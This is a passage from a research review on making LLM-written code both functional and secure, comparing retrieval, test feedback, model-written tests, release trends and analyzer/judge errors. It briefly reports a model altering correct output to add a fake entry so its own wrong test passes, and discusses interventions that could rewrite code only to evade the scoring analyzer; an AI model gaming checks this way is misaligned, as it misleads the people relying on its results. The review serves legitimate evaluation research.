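| Without → with retrieval | pass@1 | Security rate | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RESCUE** | | | |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 86.8 → 87.9% | 65.1 → 72.8% | 59.7 → 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.3 → 86.2% | 61.3 → 72.1% | 51.2 → 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88.3 → 80.6% | 66.0 → 81.5% | 59.3 → 65.1% |
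| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 → 77.6% | 63.7 → 69.7% | 53.7 → 56.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.7 → 77.3% | 68.9 → 77.6% | 58.2 → 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.4 → 83.5% | 71.4 → 79.1% | 64.6 → 69.7% |
| **SEEK** | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6 → 89.6% | 68.9 → 85.5% | 64.7 → 77.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.8 → 81.1% | 65.3 → 72.1% | 55.5 → 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.1 → 81.7% | 68.7 → 83.0% | 61.3 → 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 88.1 → 82.1% | 69.5 → 78.2% | 60.9 → 65.3% |
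| Qwen3.6-35B | 88.1 → 87.9% | 68.7 → 76.4% | 63.2 → 68.5% |

On average, RESCUE raised the security rate by 9.4 points and secure-pass@1 by 6.3 points, but lowered pass@1 by 2.7 points. SEEK raised the security rate by 10.8 points and secure-pass@1 by 7.7 points, but lowered pass@1 by 3.3 points. Both methods improved security with a small loss of function, and every model tested showed a net gain.

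Shi and Zhang also reran several rival methods, including INDICT, in which critic models discuss a draft's security and helpfulness before the model revises it. INDICT raised the security rate by an average of 15.9 points, well above RESCUE's gain, but lowered pass@1 by 43.5 points and secure-pass@1 by 23.0. On Llama 3.1 8B, 79.8% of its programs were secure, but only 16.0% were both secure and working.

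Simple retrieval did little good. SecCoder, which inserts the most similar secure program in full, lowered secure-pass@1 by 1.2 points on average. When Shi and Zhang used their own examples without condensing or shortening them, Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.3%, compared with 53.7% without retrieval. They attribute this to unrelated code in the examples, which distracts the model and leads to poorer matches.

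RESCUE's gains also appear under dynamic tests. On CWEval's Python, C and C++ tasks, secure-pass@1 rose by 5 to 13 points for the three models tested. On CodeGuard+, the average gain was 8.7 points for weaknesses that had examples in the store and 3.9 for those that did not.

There is less evidence that SEEK helps with unfamiliar weaknesses. Gadey and colleagues report a secure-pass@1 of 85.2% on 23 tasks whose CWEs have no fixes attached in the graph. That is higher than SEEK's 77.4% on the whole benchmark, so those tasks are probably easier than average. They don't report the same model's score on those tasks without SEEK, which would show whether retrieval helped.

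SEEK's headline score is 7.75 points higher than RESCUE's, but SEEK used Gemma 4 31B as the generator and RESCUE used DeepSeek-V3. When both use Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to generate code, SEEK's lead is 4.5 points (69.6% against 65.1%). Part of that lead may come from Gemma 4, which still does all of SEEK's planning and selection, whereas in RESCUE the generating model analyses the task itself. The base model also scored two points higher in SEEK's tests than in RESCUE's.

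The graph and the selection step together account for about a third of the gain on Gemma 4, since an ordinary search over all the fixes still gave 73.4%. The 64.5% conditional score printed for this model without SEEK must be wrong because it is lower than the joint score. Dividing secure-pass@1 by pass@1 gives 69% without SEEK and 86% with it.

### Security tests before and after the first draft

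Security tests can help when a developer puts them in the prompt to make the requirements concrete, or runs them on a draft and returns the failures to the model. Studies that compare a single attempt with a test-and-repair loop often mix these two effects, because the two methods start from different drafts. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) separated the effects in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, using an experimental setup called SecTDD.

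The researchers divided each task's tests into a visible set, which may appear in prompts and feedback, and a hidden set, which is used only for the final score. Both sets contain functional and security tests, but they cover different behaviours or attacks, so a model can't pass the hidden tests by memorising the visible inputs. In one URL-checking task, the hidden attacks include addresses such as `https://example.com@evil.org`, where the trusted name is only a user name and the browser goes to `evil.org`.

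The study uses 31 Python tasks covering 16 CWEs. Nine come from CWEval, 11 from CodeGuard+ and 11 from SALLM, another collection of security prompts. Liang and colleagues built new tests for the CodeGuard+ and SALLM tasks and checked them with a secure solution and a working but vulnerable one. Language models and then three doctoral students reviewed the results.

The experiments covered five models in nine model-benchmark combinations, as not every model was tested on every benchmark. With several methods and five repetitions per task, this comes to 2,705 runs. The main outcome, hidden joint success, is the share of programs that pass all hidden functional and security tests.

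Including all visible tests in the first prompt raised hidden joint success by 19.3 points on average. Success rose in seven of the nine combinations and fell in two. The largest gain was for Qwen3-32B on CWEval, from 22.2% to 73.3%.

One of the losses was on SALLM, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 45.5% to 41.8%. Its programs worked more often with the tests in the prompt, but its security rate dropped from 74.5% to 56.4%. The other was on CodeGuard+, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.1% to 81.8%. The losses amount to two and four programs out of 55, so chance could explain either.

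In the feedback experiments, every method started from the same draft, byte for byte, so any difference in the result comes from the revisions. Each method allowed at most two revisions and stopped when all visible tests passed. Raw feedback returned the logs of every failed test. Structured feedback returned at most two failures, security failures first, each with a short description of the required behaviour.

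| | Drafts | Revised | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured feedback | 465 | 252 | 80 | 0 |
| Raw feedback | 465 | 252 | 83 | 3 |
| Structured feedback on drafts written with the tests in view | 330 | 47 | 18 | 0 |

A draft counts as "repaired" if it failed the hidden tests and its final version passed them all, and as "broken" if the reverse happened. Structured and raw feedback each produced a net gain of 80 programs, or 17 percentage points. Each did better than the other on six drafts, and they tied on the remaining 453. Receiving a real test failure clearly matters more here than how the message presents it.

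The joint counts don't reflect all the programs that feedback broke. Structured feedback broke eight working programs and raw feedback broke 15, but most of these were insecure before the feedback, so losing function didn't change their joint result.

Half of the 80 structured repairs made a working but vulnerable program secure without breaking it. PromSec, whose loop ran only a static analyzer, rarely achieved this. Functional tests in the loop make it harder for the model to finish by deleting code.

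### Programs that pass only the tests in view

Liang and colleagues take the programs that pass every visible test and measure what fraction of them still fail at least one hidden test.

| | Pass all visible tests | Of these, fail a hidden test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests or feedback | 213 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Tests in the first prompt | 389 | 73 | 18.8% |
| Raw feedback | 360 | 49 | 13.6% |
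| Structured feedback | 360 | 50 | 13.9% |

A higher share means that passing the visible tests is weaker evidence once the model has used them. It doesn't make a method worse overall. With tests in the prompt, 316 programs passed both sets, compared with 201 without them.

Raw feedback left unchanged the 213 shared drafts that already passed every visible test, and got another 147 to pass them. Of those 147, 37 (about one in four) still failed a hidden test. Raw feedback would have appeared to gain 32 points if the visible tests had also provided the final score, but the gain on the hidden tests was 17 points.

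A feedback loop also can't trigger a revision when no visible test fails. With the tests in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed every visible CodeGuard+ test in all 55 runs, so the loop never triggered one. By the printed scores, ten of the resulting programs failed a hidden test, although the paper's text gives the number as five. More varied tests might have changed these programs, but more rounds of feedback wouldn't have.

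No difference between methods is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 2,705 runs repeat only 31 tasks, and results for the same task tend to agree. The repairs are still real changes to specific drafts, and they occurred on all three benchmarks.

Liang and colleagues relied on tests written for a known weakness. Where no such tests exist, a system has to create its own.

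### Tests written by the model

SecGent, the method proposed in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, combines retrieval with tests that a language model writes. It searches 944 CWE records that a model has reworded to be closer to code. To build the search query, a model describes an insecure way of doing the task. SecGent then ranks the results and keeps five. These include the benchmark's intended weakness, or a direct subtype of it, for 89.1% of CWEval's tasks, compared with 47.1% when the search uses the task description and the original records.

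The model then writes one functional and one security test before writing any code. It generates the program without seeing the tests, and SecGent runs the tests on it. If either fails, the model can try up to twice to repair the program. SecGent accepts a repair only if it makes a failed test pass without causing the other to fail. This process doesn't use CWEval's own tests, which provide the final score.

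The table compares SecGent with four alternatives on CWEval's 119 tasks. The first three figures are averages over four open models with 14 to 30 billion parameters, and the last three are for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. CodeGuarder retrieves explanations and pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. In the AutoGen setup, a reviewer model comments on the program without running tests.

| | Open: pass@1 | Security rate | secure-pass@1 | Sonnet: pass@1 | Security rate | secure-pass@1 |
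|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 73.0% | 54.2% | 51.7% | 84.7% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Five CWE descriptions | 69.5% | 70.4% | 61.9% | 89.6% | 89.1% | 86.6% |
| CodeGuarder | 60.1% | 59.6% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 73.3% | 69.6% |
| AutoGen | 79.1% | 62.4% | 59.1% | 89.9% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| SecGent | 79.6% | 76.9% | 71.6% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 92.1% |

On the open models, CodeGuarder improves security, but fewer of its programs work, so almost none of the gain appears in the joint score. More of AutoGen's programs work, but its security gain is about half that of the five CWE descriptions. SecGent improves both security and the share of programs that work.

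One task shows how security advice can damage function. The program must store user-supplied values in a web response header, and an attacker can add header lines if the program accepts line breaks. Given only the task, Qwen3-Coder-30B failed to check for line breaks in all five attempts. With five CWE descriptions in the prompt, four of five attempts blocked line breaks but also accepted only a single language code, so they rejected ordinary values such as `en-US, en;q=0.9`. With SecGent, four of five attempts passed both the functional and the security tests.

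The tests contribute less than the retrieval and the generation prompt. Without repairs, SecGent's secure-pass@1 is about two points lower on the open models and 2.7 points lower on Sonnet. Across all five models, SecGent accepted 291 repairs. By CWEval's scoring, 71 of them turned a program that wasn't both working and secure into one that was, and 11 did the reverse. In 66 of the 71 successes, the original program hadn't worked, so the tests mostly helped with function.

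Some of the 11 failures came from wrong tests. In one task, the program had to return the output of the `ls -l` command for a directory. The model's test wrongly required the list to include the directory's own name. The original program was correct, but the model changed it to add a fake entry to the list, and SecGent accepted the change because the test then passed.

SecTDD repaired 80 of 465 drafts (17.2%) with structured feedback, compared with 71 of 2,975 (2.4%) for SecGent. SecTDD's human-reviewed tests targeted a known weakness, which helps with repair. SecGent's drafts had also benefited from earlier security advice, so they had fewer mistakes left to correct.

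### A general security instruction

The simplest intervention is to add a sentence asking for secure code, and its effect depends on the model. On SecTDD's nine CWEval tasks, a general reminder raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's hidden joint success from 28.9% to 44.4% but cut Qwen3-32B's from 22.2% to 11.1%. In the earlier repository experiments with agents, a similar sentence added more than 15 points for three of four models.

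The SecGent study also tested an instruction on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run and revise its own programs. Using Sonnet 5.5, the agent attempted 48 CWEval tasks five times each with two prompts. One asked it to check that the code compiled and behaved as specified, and the other asked for code that was both functional and secure, without naming any weakness.

With the second prompt, pass@1 fell from 94.2% to 88.8% and the security rate rose from 87.1% to 91.2%. Secure-pass@1 barely moved, from 86.7% to 87.9%. For the 240 programs written with each prompt, these scores correspond to the following outcomes:

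| | Works and is secure | Works but is vulnerable | Secure but doesn't work | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, functional prompt | 208 | 18 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Code, security prompt | 211 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| SecGent | 224 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

The security prompt cut the number of working but vulnerable programs from 18 to two and added three working, secure programs. Overall, 13 fewer programs worked. The joint score counts only the three added programs, which makes the prompt look almost pointless. But a developer may well prefer the results with the prompt, because ordinary use is more likely to reveal a broken program than a hidden vulnerability.

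SecGent produced 13 more good programs than Claude Code with the security prompt, and none of its working programs failed the security tests. The 13-program lead is equivalent to fewer than three of the 48 tasks, and many of the tasks are translations of one another, so the lead could shrink on a broader set.

### What each method needs at run time

The methods differ in what someone must provide for each task and in how often they call a model.

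| Method | Information about the weakness | Tests | Extra model calls per program | Average gain in joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | A person writes constraints | None | None, but 25 beams and repeated attempts | 12 points |
| RESCUE | Predicted from the task | None | Two | 6 points |
| SEEK | Predicted from the task | None | Two to four | 8 points |
| Tests in the prompt | Contained in the tests | Supplied by people | None | 19 points |
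| Test feedback | Contained in the tests | Supplied by people | 0.8 on average, at most two | 17 points |
| SecGent | Predicted from the task | Written by a model | About five to eight | 20 points on open models, 11 on Sonnet |

The gains come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The average for constrained decoding covers the six models without SVEN and uses beam sampling as the baseline.

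Constrained decoding makes sense when a team already knows the danger and controls the decoder, such as a team that runs its own model and wants to ban an unsafe function everywhere. Putting tests in the prompt is attractive for a component that already has a security test suite, since it requires no extra calls. RESCUE and SEEK require the least work from the user, but they add waiting time. SEEK takes roughly 20 to 30 seconds per program in the examples Gadey and colleagues timed, and planning and selection can take more than half of that. SecGent and the feedback loop also need a safe environment for running untrusted code.

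A developer could instead use the extra calls to generate more drafts. With five programs generated from the plain task description and a perfect way to pick a good one, the four open models in the SecGent study would succeed on 67.4% of tasks and Sonnet on 87.4%. SecGent scores higher with a single program, at 71.6% for the open models and 92.1% for Sonnet.

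## Joint scores across model releases and coding agents

Newer models write more code that is both working and secure, even without a security intervention, but every model family still writes some working code that is insecure. Two 2026 studies tested successive releases on CWEval with prompts that don't mention security. Both tracked the functionality-security gap, which is pass@k minus secure-pass@k.

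### Smarter but not safer

In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues tested four releases each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama. They sampled ten programs per task, 14,280 in all, and scored them at k = 10.

| First → last release | pass@10, last | secure-pass@10, last | Gap, last | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo → GPT-5.2 | 92% | 82% | 10 points | −22 points |
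| Claude 3.5 → 4.5 Sonnet | 93% | 75% | 18 points | −13 points |
| Llama 3 → Llama 4 Scout | 89% | 64% | 25 points | no clear change |

The paper's title is harsher than its results. Function scores on this benchmark were near the ceiling from the start, so the 22-point narrowing of the gap for GPT models must come almost entirely from more secure code. Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement marginal and cite a change of about −5 points, but that figure covers only the first upgrade, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o.

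They also conclude that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have stagnated. They base this on Llama alone, and Llama 4 Scout differs in size from the three models before it.

### Thirty-two models from seven families

In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues tested a wider range of open-weight models. They compared three successive releases from each of seven families, five of them open-weight, and included smaller versions where they existed. They scored 100 programs per task from each of 32 models, for a total of 380,800.

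The table shows how many percentage points the gap changed from the first release of each family's flagship, its main large model. A minus sign means the gap narrowed, and a dash means no statistically significant change.

| First → middle → newest flagship | Middle, k = 1 | Newest, k = 1 | Middle, k = 50 | Newest, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro → 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | – | −11.4 | −10.7 |
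| GPT-4o → GPT-5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 | −18.1 | −14.8 |
| Qwen 3 → Qwen 3 Coder → Qwen 3.5 | – | −5.0 | +7.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 → V3.2 → V4 Pro | – | −9.4 | −11.4 | −16.0 |
| GLM 4.5 → 4.7 → 5.2 | – | −4.6 | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Kimi K2 → K2.5 → K2.7 Code | – | −3.7 | +3.6 | – |
| MiniMax M2.1 → M2.5 → M3 | – | −5.6 | – | −8.5 |

By the newest release, the gap had narrowed in every family for at least one value of k. At k = 1, the gaps now range from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results for OpenAI's models are close in the two studies, with the gap at k = 1 falling from 36 to 14 points in the earlier study and from 30 to 13 in this one.

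The gap between pass@1 and secure-pass@1 needs to be read together with the scores themselves, as Google's results show. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, pass@1 rose from 69% to 94% and secure-pass@1 from about 38% to 66%, so the gap barely changed. Yet the share of working programs that were vulnerable fell from about 44% to 30%, and no other model family gained as much in secure-pass@1. At k = 50, pass@k had less room to rise, so the gain in secure-pass@k narrowed the gap.

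The effect of k is different for Qwen, GLM and Kimi, whose middle releases widened the gap at k = 50 but not at k = 1. Suppose 2 of a model's 100 programs for a task are working and secure. The model then scores 2% on that task at secure-pass@1 but 75% at secure-pass@50. If the next release produces no such programs, the average across tasks hardly moves at k = 1 but drops noticeably at k = 50. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that the middle releases lost the ability to solve some tasks securely at all. A developer who generates and tests many drafts would notice this loss, unlike one who accepts the first answer.

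The results contradict the claim that open-weight models stagnate, but they don't show which family is improving fastest, because the time between a family's first and newest release ranges from about five months for MiniMax to more than two years for Google and OpenAI. Families with later first releases also have less room for improvement.

### Compact models

Many companies release a smaller, cheaper model alongside their flagship. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 11 such pairs at both values of k. In 13 of the 22 comparisons, they found no clear difference in the gap. In eight of the other nine, the smaller model had the wider gap.

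DeepSeek V4 Flash almost matches V4 Pro on function, but its gap at k = 1 is about six points wider, so a functional benchmark would not show this weakness. GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is also about six points wider than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Luna writes less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini.

The one exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap at k = 1 is about five points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The two models have about the same secure-pass@1, so Flash's pass@1 must be about five points lower. Flash writes fewer programs that work but are vulnerable, and no more that are both working and secure. Flash is six months newer than 3.1 Pro, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

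### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

Two weaknesses remain in nearly all working code from almost every model in both studies. One is log injection (CWE-117), in which a program writes user input to a log without removing line breaks:

```python
log.write(f"{now} login failed for {name}\n")
```

An attacker can submit a name that contains a line break followed by `12:04 login succeeded for admin`, which adds a false entry to the log. In HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), an attacker uses line breaks to add lines to a web response.

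The models can probably make this repair, which takes a single step, but don't make it unless asked. GPT-5 made more than half of its working programs secure against response splitting, though GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that improvement. In the retrieval experiments described earlier, Qwen3-Coder-30B also began to block line breaks when its prompt described likely weaknesses.

Models may be starting to get better at avoiding log injection. The security company Veracode tests models for four types of flaw, and its average security pass rate rose from 56% in July 2026 to 62% in October. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that cryptography and SQL injection stayed flat and cross-site scripting rose only from 15% to 18%, so most of the gain must come from log injection. These rates measure only security, though, so a program that logs nothing would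 also pass.

Other weaknesses have returned in newer models. When a task involves searching text for a pattern, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek use a plain text search. The newest ones treat the user's pattern as a regular expression, a more powerful search language. This added feature makes the code vulnerable, because a crafted pattern can keep the program busy for a very long time.

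Cannavale and colleagues found an even sharper reversal for out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of an array. None of GPT-4 Turbo's working programs had this flaw, but all of GPT-5.2's did, even though the overall gap had narrowed by 22 points. They attribute the reversal to newer models attempting more complex pointer arithmetic. CWEval tests several weaknesses with only one or two tasks each, so a jump from 0 to 100% can reflect a different approach to a single problem.

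Results for the same weakness also vary by language, often because of the libraries, so a model's security score partly reflects the libraries it was given. Among working programs that check a signed login token, 73% are vulnerable in Go but 4% in Python, where the library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm. For unsafe deserialization, the figures are 80% in Python and 0% in JavaScript. CWEval's Python prompt imports an unsafe loader, which most programs then use, while the JavaScript loader is safe by default.

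### Coding agents on real projects

An agent's score depends on both its model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* scores combinations of the two on Python repository tasks from SusVibes. Each agent attempts every task once and is told to follow security best practices. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, but it publishes functional and joint scores for the same programs.

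The table combines its leaderboard with scores from *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). The last column is the joint score divided by the functional score.

| Date in 2026 | Harness and model | Works | Works and is secure | Gap | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39 points | 13% |
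| 19 March | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 74 points | 13% |
| 25 April | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 61 points | 28% |
| 25 April | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 40 points | 36% |
| 17 June | Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 29% | 44 points | 40% |
| 8 September | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 41 points | 32% |
| 8 September | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 48 points | 30% |
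| 8 September | Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41 points | 44% |
| 8 September | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48 points | 42% |
| 8 September | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 50 points | 43% |

Of these agents, Claude Sonnet 4 has both the smallest gap and the lowest joint score, because little of its code works. Fable 5.1 has a wider gap but produces six times as many programs that are both functional and secure. The secure share of working code has roughly tripled since February, but the gap alone doesn't show this progress.

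The coding agent can matter as much as the model. Fable 5 scored 29% in Cursor and 19.6% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 wrote far more working code in Cursor than in Codex, but only slightly more code that both worked and was secure.

The ranking also depends on how recalled solutions are scored. The tasks come from public projects, so the official fixes may have been in a model's training data. Endor Labs checks for signs of recall and counts recalled solutions as failures, which puts Fable 5.1 at 37.4% and Opus 5 at 32.4%. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, also gives the scores with those solutions counted as successes, which puts Opus 5 ahead, at 46.4% to 41.3%. Neither rule is quite fair, since an agent that recalled a fix might or might not have found it unaided. If the checks caught every case, each model's unaided score lies between its two figures. The ranges overlap, so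 the two models can't be ranked.

GPT-5.6 Sol has a gap of 13 points on CWEval and 48 on these repository tasks, even though only the repository prompts mention security. The gap therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model. Lagonsin (2026) reports a similar contrast in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, a study funded by the security company Checkmarx. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers were both functional and free of the intended flaw.

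BaxBench suggests more progress. In 2025, Vero and colleagues found that the best model wrote working backends for 62% of tasks and that exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. In October 2026, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reported three runs of 28 scenarios each without a security reminder. Each run produced 23 to 26 working backends, of which 16 to 18 were also secure, for a joint score of roughly 60%. The runs used only FastAPI and Flask, two popular Python frameworks, so the result can't be compared directly with the 2025 average over 14 frameworks.

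Conversations add another difficulty. On MT-Sec, the share of correct and secure programs fell by 20–27% when researchers spread a request over several turns.

### The same agent in safe and unsafe surroundings

An agent's joint score can also change with the code around the task. In November 2026, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* described an experiment with 20 gaps in real C and C++ projects. Each gap came in two versions with identical instructions, but similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in only one of them.

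GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of runs with the secure code nearby and 42% with the insecure code. Across five models, the success rate was an average of 35 points lower with the insecure code, and the smallest drop was 25 points. A run counts as a success if the project compiles and a known attack fails, which is a weaker functional standard than passing tests.

The effect was smaller when agents wrote whole web backends beside unrelated applications. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the joint score by an average of 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Telling agents to follow the existing code style strengthened both effects.

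When the researchers asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases. When asked to explain their choice, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 77% of cases. The agents often had the knowledge they needed, as with log injection, but followed the project's existing code instead. A team could therefore raise an agent's joint score by repairing that code, without changing the model.

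### What drives the improvement

Scores for released models show how those models behave on the tested tasks, but not which change in training made a newer model safer, because a new release usually changes the data, the training method and sometimes the size together. CWEval has been public since early 2025, so some later models may have trained on its tasks.

Model size alone doesn't explain the narrower gap, because DeepSeek V3.2 has as many parameters as V3 and a gap 11 points narrower at k = 50. Reasoning before answering isn't necessary either, because the gap still narrowed for GPT-5.2 when Cannavale and colleagues switched reasoning off.

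There is also little sign that the published defences are responsible. *From Model to Breach* (2025) found that the latest open-weight models were still vulnerable in the earliest reported scenarios. It suggests that developers may have avoided the available defences because these impair function. Only the developers could settle this, for instance by training the same model with and without a security component.

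### Old interventions and current base models

Most of the steering and fine-tuning results come from models with about 7 billion parameters, which fail in different ways from current flagship models. Without steering, CodeLlama-7B writes working code in 41% of CWEval attempts and code that is both working and secure in 19%. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are 94% and 66%. A method that raises CodeLlama's joint score by making more of its code work could raise Gemini's function score by at most six points, but could lower it by much more.

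Models also differ in which vulnerabilities remain in their code. SVEN's training pairs cover neither log injection nor response splitting. A method trained on these pairs could still teach a small model to write parameterised queries but add little to a newer model that already writes them. SecGent, for instance, raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's joint score only about half as much as those of weaker open models.

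Lost function also lowers the joint score more when the base model is strong. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* tested a system that supplies relevant security requirements while the model works. In one run, the share of working backends that were secure rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working backends fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

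A gain measured on an older model can't simply be added to a newer model's score. Researchers need to run the current model with and without the intervention, using the same tasks and tests, and include a plain security reminder as a control. For methods that need access to the weights, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 would be a practical place to start, because its weights are public and its gap on CWEval isn't clearly different from that of the 397-billion-parameter flagship.

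## Errors in the tests, analyzers and judges behind the score

A joint score combines a verdict on each program's function with a verdict on its security. Either verdict can be a false pass, which accepts a broken or vulnerable program, or a false failure, which rejects one that is fine. These errors change the score and can also change which of two methods scores higher.

### Three analyzers on the same code

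Dai and colleagues ran three static analyzers on the 1,140 programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote for BigCodeBench after SafeCoder training. CodeQL passed 98.8% of them, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%.

Analyzers can also give opposite results on whether a method helps. With DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral on SecCodePLT+, PromSec's security rate was lower than the base model's when measured with Bearer, but higher when measured with Bandit, the analyzer that PromSec's loop is designed to satisfy.

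Dai and colleagues measured the errors by checking a random sample of programs by hand. Mistral had written the programs for SecCodePLT+ with a SVEN prefix. The paper's text gives the sample size as 44, but every row of the results adds up to 42 (21 vulnerable and 21 secure). The last two rows show the results for language models acting as judges.

| Oracle | Vulnerable programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
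|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs, while the Llama judge flagged every program, secure or not. The Qwen judge once reported that a program leaked secrets through its log, although the program had no log.

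Dai and colleagues' joint scores require all three analyzers to pass a program, but this helps only partly. By the figures above, the three together catch 9 to 14 of the 21 vulnerable programs, depending on how much their reports overlap, so they still miss at least a third. They also wrongly flag 6 to 8 of the 21 secure programs, while CodeQL alone flagged none.

Sun and colleagues obtained a much better result with CodeQL. They inspected 40 programs by hand and agreed with CodeQL on 37. It caught 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs and raised one false alarm, about a number that easily fitted its buffer. The sample makes CodeQL look somewhat too good because half of its programs were flagged, whereas CodeQL typically flags about a quarter of programs in their results. At that rate, if CodeQL is wrong equally often about flagged programs and equally often about unflagged ones as in the sample,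 it catches about 76% of the vulnerable programs.

The difference probably lies in the tasks. Sun and colleagues used 12 queries written for particular test scenarios, and earlier researchers had already reported two errors in the query set. CodeQL also works best when it can recognise where untrusted data enters a program, such as in a web request, but many functions in Dai and colleagues' tasks take their input as ordinary arguments. This may also explain why CodeQL did not flag a program presented by Tessa and colleagues, in which SVEN's code unpacks a login token with Python's unsafe pickle module. Bandit and GPT-4o both flagged it. Tessa and colleagues blame the error-handling block around the call, but the token also arrives in an ordinary argument.

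Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a vulnerability. One program that Dai and colleagues count as a CodeQL miss runs a shell script chosen by the caller. The task asked for a function that runs a given script, so a reviewer could reasonably call the program secure.

Analyzers also differ in the weaknesses they cover. *PurpCode* (2025) found that, on generated code, Amazon's CodeGuru detected 11 of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses, while CodeQL detected four.

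### How a wrong verdict moves secure-pass@1

Let G be the share of programs that work and are secure, and V the share that work but are vulnerable. Suppose the functional tests make no mistakes, and the security oracle flags a fraction r of the vulnerable programs and a fraction f of the secure ones. Then

```
measured secure-pass@1 = G × (1 − f) + V × (1 − r)
```

In the `unsubscribe` example, G and V are both 30%, so the true score is 30%. At the error rates in the table, the measured score would be 57% with CodeQL, 39% with Bearer, 6% with the Qwen judge and 0% with the Llama judge.

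If r equals f, the oracle flags vulnerable and secure programs at the same rate, and the formula reduces to (1 − r) × pass@1. The score then ranks models by function alone, although it appears to measure both function and security.

Even when the error rates are the same for both methods, a comparison can rank them in the wrong order. If an oracle misses most vulnerabilities, removing them barely raises the measured score, but breaking programs still lowers it. An intervention that raises G therefore gets a lower measured score if it also lowers V by more than (1 − f)/(1 − r) times as much. For CodeQL in this sample, that factor is 1.1. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, SVEN on CodeGen-2.7B raised G by three points and lowered V by ten, well past that threshold. If those results were exactly right, secure-pass@1 measured with CodeQL's error rates would fall from 47.6% to 41.6%.

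Errors that differ between the two methods can produce an apparent gain where there is none. Suppose an analyzer catches half of the vulnerable `unsubscribe` programs, which gives a measured score of 45%. If an intervention only rewrites the vulnerable code in forms the analyzer misses, the score rises to 60% even though no program has become safer. This risk is greatest when the same analyzer both guides the model and scores it.

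### Guiding a model with an analyzer

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, published in November 2026, tests that danger by guiding models with analyzers and scoring the results with independent oracles. The researchers ran Semgrep, an analyzer with 225 pattern rules in this setup, after every line the model wrote. When Semgrep reported a problem, their software deleted the flagged code and let the model continue with a warning. The Comment version puts the warning in the program as a comment. The Steering version, which is unrelated to activation steering, puts the warning in the prompt with a recommended fix that the model should follow only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

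They compared both versions with PromSec, FDSP and Self-Refine. FDSP repairs a finished draft using Bandit's reports, while in Self-Refine the model criticises its own code without an analyzer. The three models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

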